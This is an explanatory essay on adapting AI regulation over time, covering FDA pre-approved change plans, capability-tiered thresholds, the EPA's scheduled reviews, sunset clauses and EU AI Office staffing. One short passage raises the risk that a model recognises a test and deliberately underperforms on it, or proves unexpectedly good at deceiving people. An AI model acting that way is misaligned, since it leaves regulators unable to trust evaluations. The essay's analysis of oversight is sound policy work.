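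The plan has three parts. The maker first describes each intended change specifically enough for the FDA to assess it. The maker then sets out a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker doesn't have to apply again to release a change that fits the plan's description and passes its tests. Changes that the plan doesn't describe go through the ordinary rules and may need a new application. The FDA generally expects planned changes to keep the device within its original intended use.

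Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans so that a radiologist can examine urgent cases first. Its plan lets it retrain the software on scans from new hospitals and support one more make of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raise false alarms on no more than 6% of the healthy ones.

| Proposed change | Result | What the company may do |
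|---|---|---|
| Retraining on scans from ten more hospitals | Finds 94%, with 5% false alarms | Release it |
| Retraining to miss fewer small bleeds | Finds 97%, with 11% false alarms | Not release it under the plan |
| Supporting the additional scanner | Finds 93%, with 6% false alarms | Release it |
| Looking for tumours as well | Not part of the plan | Apply to the FDA again |
| Making the diagnosis without a radiologist | Not part of the plan | Apply to the FDA again |

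The method works because the device has one purpose and better performance at that purpose makes it safer. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use that could limit the changes, and better performance doesn't necessarily make it safer. For example, a model that gets better at finding flaws in software becomes more useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. If a plan listed the permitted changes and required the regulator to review all others, nearly every new model would need review.

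Pre-approval could still work for narrower changes, such as retraining a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A regulator could measure how many dangerous requests the filter stops and how many harmless ones it blocks, much as the FDA would measure missed bleeds and false alarms.

A regulator could approve in advance how requirements will change with a model's capability. Suppose it tests models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. If a model completes fewer than eight steps, its developer may offer it to anyone. If the model completes eight to 15, the developer may offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked, and at 16 or more, the developer has to apply for permission. The developer would know the consequences of a result before training the model, and the regulator would not have to negotiate them while the developer waited to launch.

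This plan depends on tests that the model cannot recognise and deliberately underperform on. It also covers only the listed dangers. A model that was poor at cyberattacks but unexpectedly good at deceiving people would pass, so the regulator would need the power to suspend the plan. Pre-approval can therefore speed up the response to an expected capability but is much less suitable for an unexpected one.

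### Planned adaptation

Regulators faced this problem long before AI. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US government programs that routinely updated old rules as knowledge improved. To count as planned adaptation, a program had to commit in advance to re-examining the rule from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for that review.

The researchers collected 32 initiatives, 28 of which involved health, safety or the environment, and found that five qualified. More than half failed an earlier check of whether the initiative had taken place and changed the substance of rules. In six cases an agency had promised to review its rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. The highway safety agency carefully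 studied what its past rules had achieved, but staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust those rules.

The five successful programs covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The sample was informal and limited to the United States, so one in six is a rough estimate of how common planned adaptation is. The researchers thought a longer search might find more.

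The air pollution program is the most useful comparison for AI. By law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its standards for six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the evidence, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. For fine particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research program to answer the questions that would arise in the next reviews.

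These reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the limit. The agency originally measured all airborne particles. When studies linked illness more strongly to small ones, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The total had been a poor proxy for illness, the same kind of failure that the Commerce Department took years to correct with MTOPS. But the EPA often missed its five-year deadlines, and it started several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to.

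Aircraft safety relies on investigations rather than scheduled reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners. By the time of the study, the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted over 80% of them.

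All five programs separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. California's review clause does too, since the Department of Technology reports and the legislature decides. But unlike the EPA, the legislature does not have to reach a decision at the end of each review. The EU's power to change its threshold would not qualify as planned adaptation, because Article 51 contains no commitment to a review on any date.

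McCray and colleagues offer several explanations for why planned adaptation is rare. Agencies are short of money for new rules and have little for old ones. They worry that changing their minds will look weak, and that companies will resist a rule that might soon disappear. McCray and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that companies prefer a flawed but stable rule to one that keeps changing, while public-interest groups fear losing if they had to fight the same battle every few years. No agency had enthusiastically promoted the idea, and in the best-known programs the push came from outside, mostly from Congress.

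A rule that looks permanent also discourages research, because there is little reason to fund evidence on a question that seems settled. A fixed review date gives researchers a reason to produce evidence in time for it. A 2016 conference discussed applying the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

### If rules are easy to change, will they mostly get weaker?

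Experts on AI policy widely accept that rules need to adapt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, recommends flexible thresholds that are "readily updated to avoid ossification". Experts disagree about what companies and the public lose when a rule can easily change.

Companies find it harder to plan when requirements can change quickly. A developer may plan a large training run a year ahead, and a threshold that changes in the meantime can add months of work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) credits the EU for its updating mechanisms but argues that rules must be specific to mean anything, and a specific rule is more likely to need changing. One compromise is to fix review dates and publish the criteria for changing a threshold, so that companies know when it could change and what would cause it.

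The public worries that amendments will mostly loosen rules. Companies have more money for lobbying than the groups that oppose them. In July 2025, civil society groups opposed any delay or renegotiation of the AI Act in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*. They campaigned again during work on the Omnibus, using Amnesty International's *Open Letter* to urge the EU to safeguard the Act, but the EU still delayed the high-risk rules.

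The record is mixed. The Omnibus added two bans as well as the delay, and the EPA's reviews tightened some standards and relaxed others. US presidents only ever raised the supercomputer limit, but ordinary computers were getting much faster. The EPA's independent scientific committee probably affected its decisions, whereas the reports that justified higher computer limits came from the administration that wanted them.

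#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it. This forces a decision, although the decision can be to wait. US rules on airline reservation systems were due to expire on 31 March 2003. About six weeks before that date, the US Department of Transportation's *Extension of Computer Reservations Systems (CRS) Regulations* (2003) proposed keeping them for another ten months while the department finished deciding whether they were still needed.

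The main question for a safety rule with an expiry date is what happens if nobody acts. If the whole rule lapses, its opponents can end it by delaying its renewal, and the public loses protection without a vote. It would be safer for an exemption or a relaxed threshold to expire, so that the stricter rule returns by default. The EU's delegated power has a five-year term but renews automatically, so it is closer to an option to cancel than to a sunset clause.

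#### Different procedures for tightening and loosening

A regulator could be allowed to tighten a rule quickly on limited evidence but have to meet a higher standard to loosen it. The Omnibus contains a version of this. It lets the Commission limit AI Act duties that overlap with other safety laws, but only if the level of protection stays the same. Article 51 has no such condition, so the Commission could use the same procedure to raise the compute threshold as to lower it.

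Requirements could be made easier to tighten than to loosen, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. The drawback is that requirements would then tend to become stricter over time, even if the risks had not grown.

Having changes made under the fast procedure expire would reduce that problem. Suppose a regulator can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after six months unless it is made permanent through the normal procedure. With the EU's three-month objection period, the regulator would have about three months to collect evidence and draft the permanent rule. If Parliament extended the objection period to six months, the temporary rule would lapse before the permanent one could start, so the time limit on the temporary rule would have to be longer or pause during extensions.

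#### Published reasons

Requiring reasons for a change is the least burdensome safeguard, and it applies whether the change tightens or loosens a requirement. A company or regulator that has to explain a change in public will find a bad one harder to defend, and the explanation gives later reviewers an assumption to check. But this safeguard can be too weak. Under the supercomputer controls, presidents raised the limits even when their reports left out much of the analysis that Congress had asked for. The safeguard is stronger when an incomplete explanation blocks the change, or when an independent body has to respond to the explanation.

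### Who does the work

Every route except the company's own requires public officials who understand the models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission told a member of Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. The difference between 36 and over 40 may come from counting at different times or in different ways.

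The EU's AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53, partly for the wider enforcement role that the Omnibus gives the office. The two groups may overlap.

If about 70 models are now above the compute threshold, a unit of 36 people has roughly two models per person. With the 103 to 306 models that the Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts for the end of 2028, it would have three to nine per person. Many models are old or closely related, which lightens the workload, but the same people also have to investigate incidents and advise on the threshold itself.

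The EU AI Office has had difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute had started with £100 million, more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million. It also reported that at least two of the EU office's staff had moved to the UK institute that year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the EU office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

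A regulator with too few staff has to rely on what companies tell it, as the US government did when it raised the supercomputer limit in 2002. In November 2026 three organisations wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Without that capacity, a faster procedure for changing the threshold would mainly let the Commission act sooner on evidence it could not check.

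New York's law partly addresses the shortage of money by splitting the full cost of running the new office among large developers, so the budget can grow with the work. Money alone won't solve the hiring problem, though, because developers also want to hire the people who can evaluate a frontier model.
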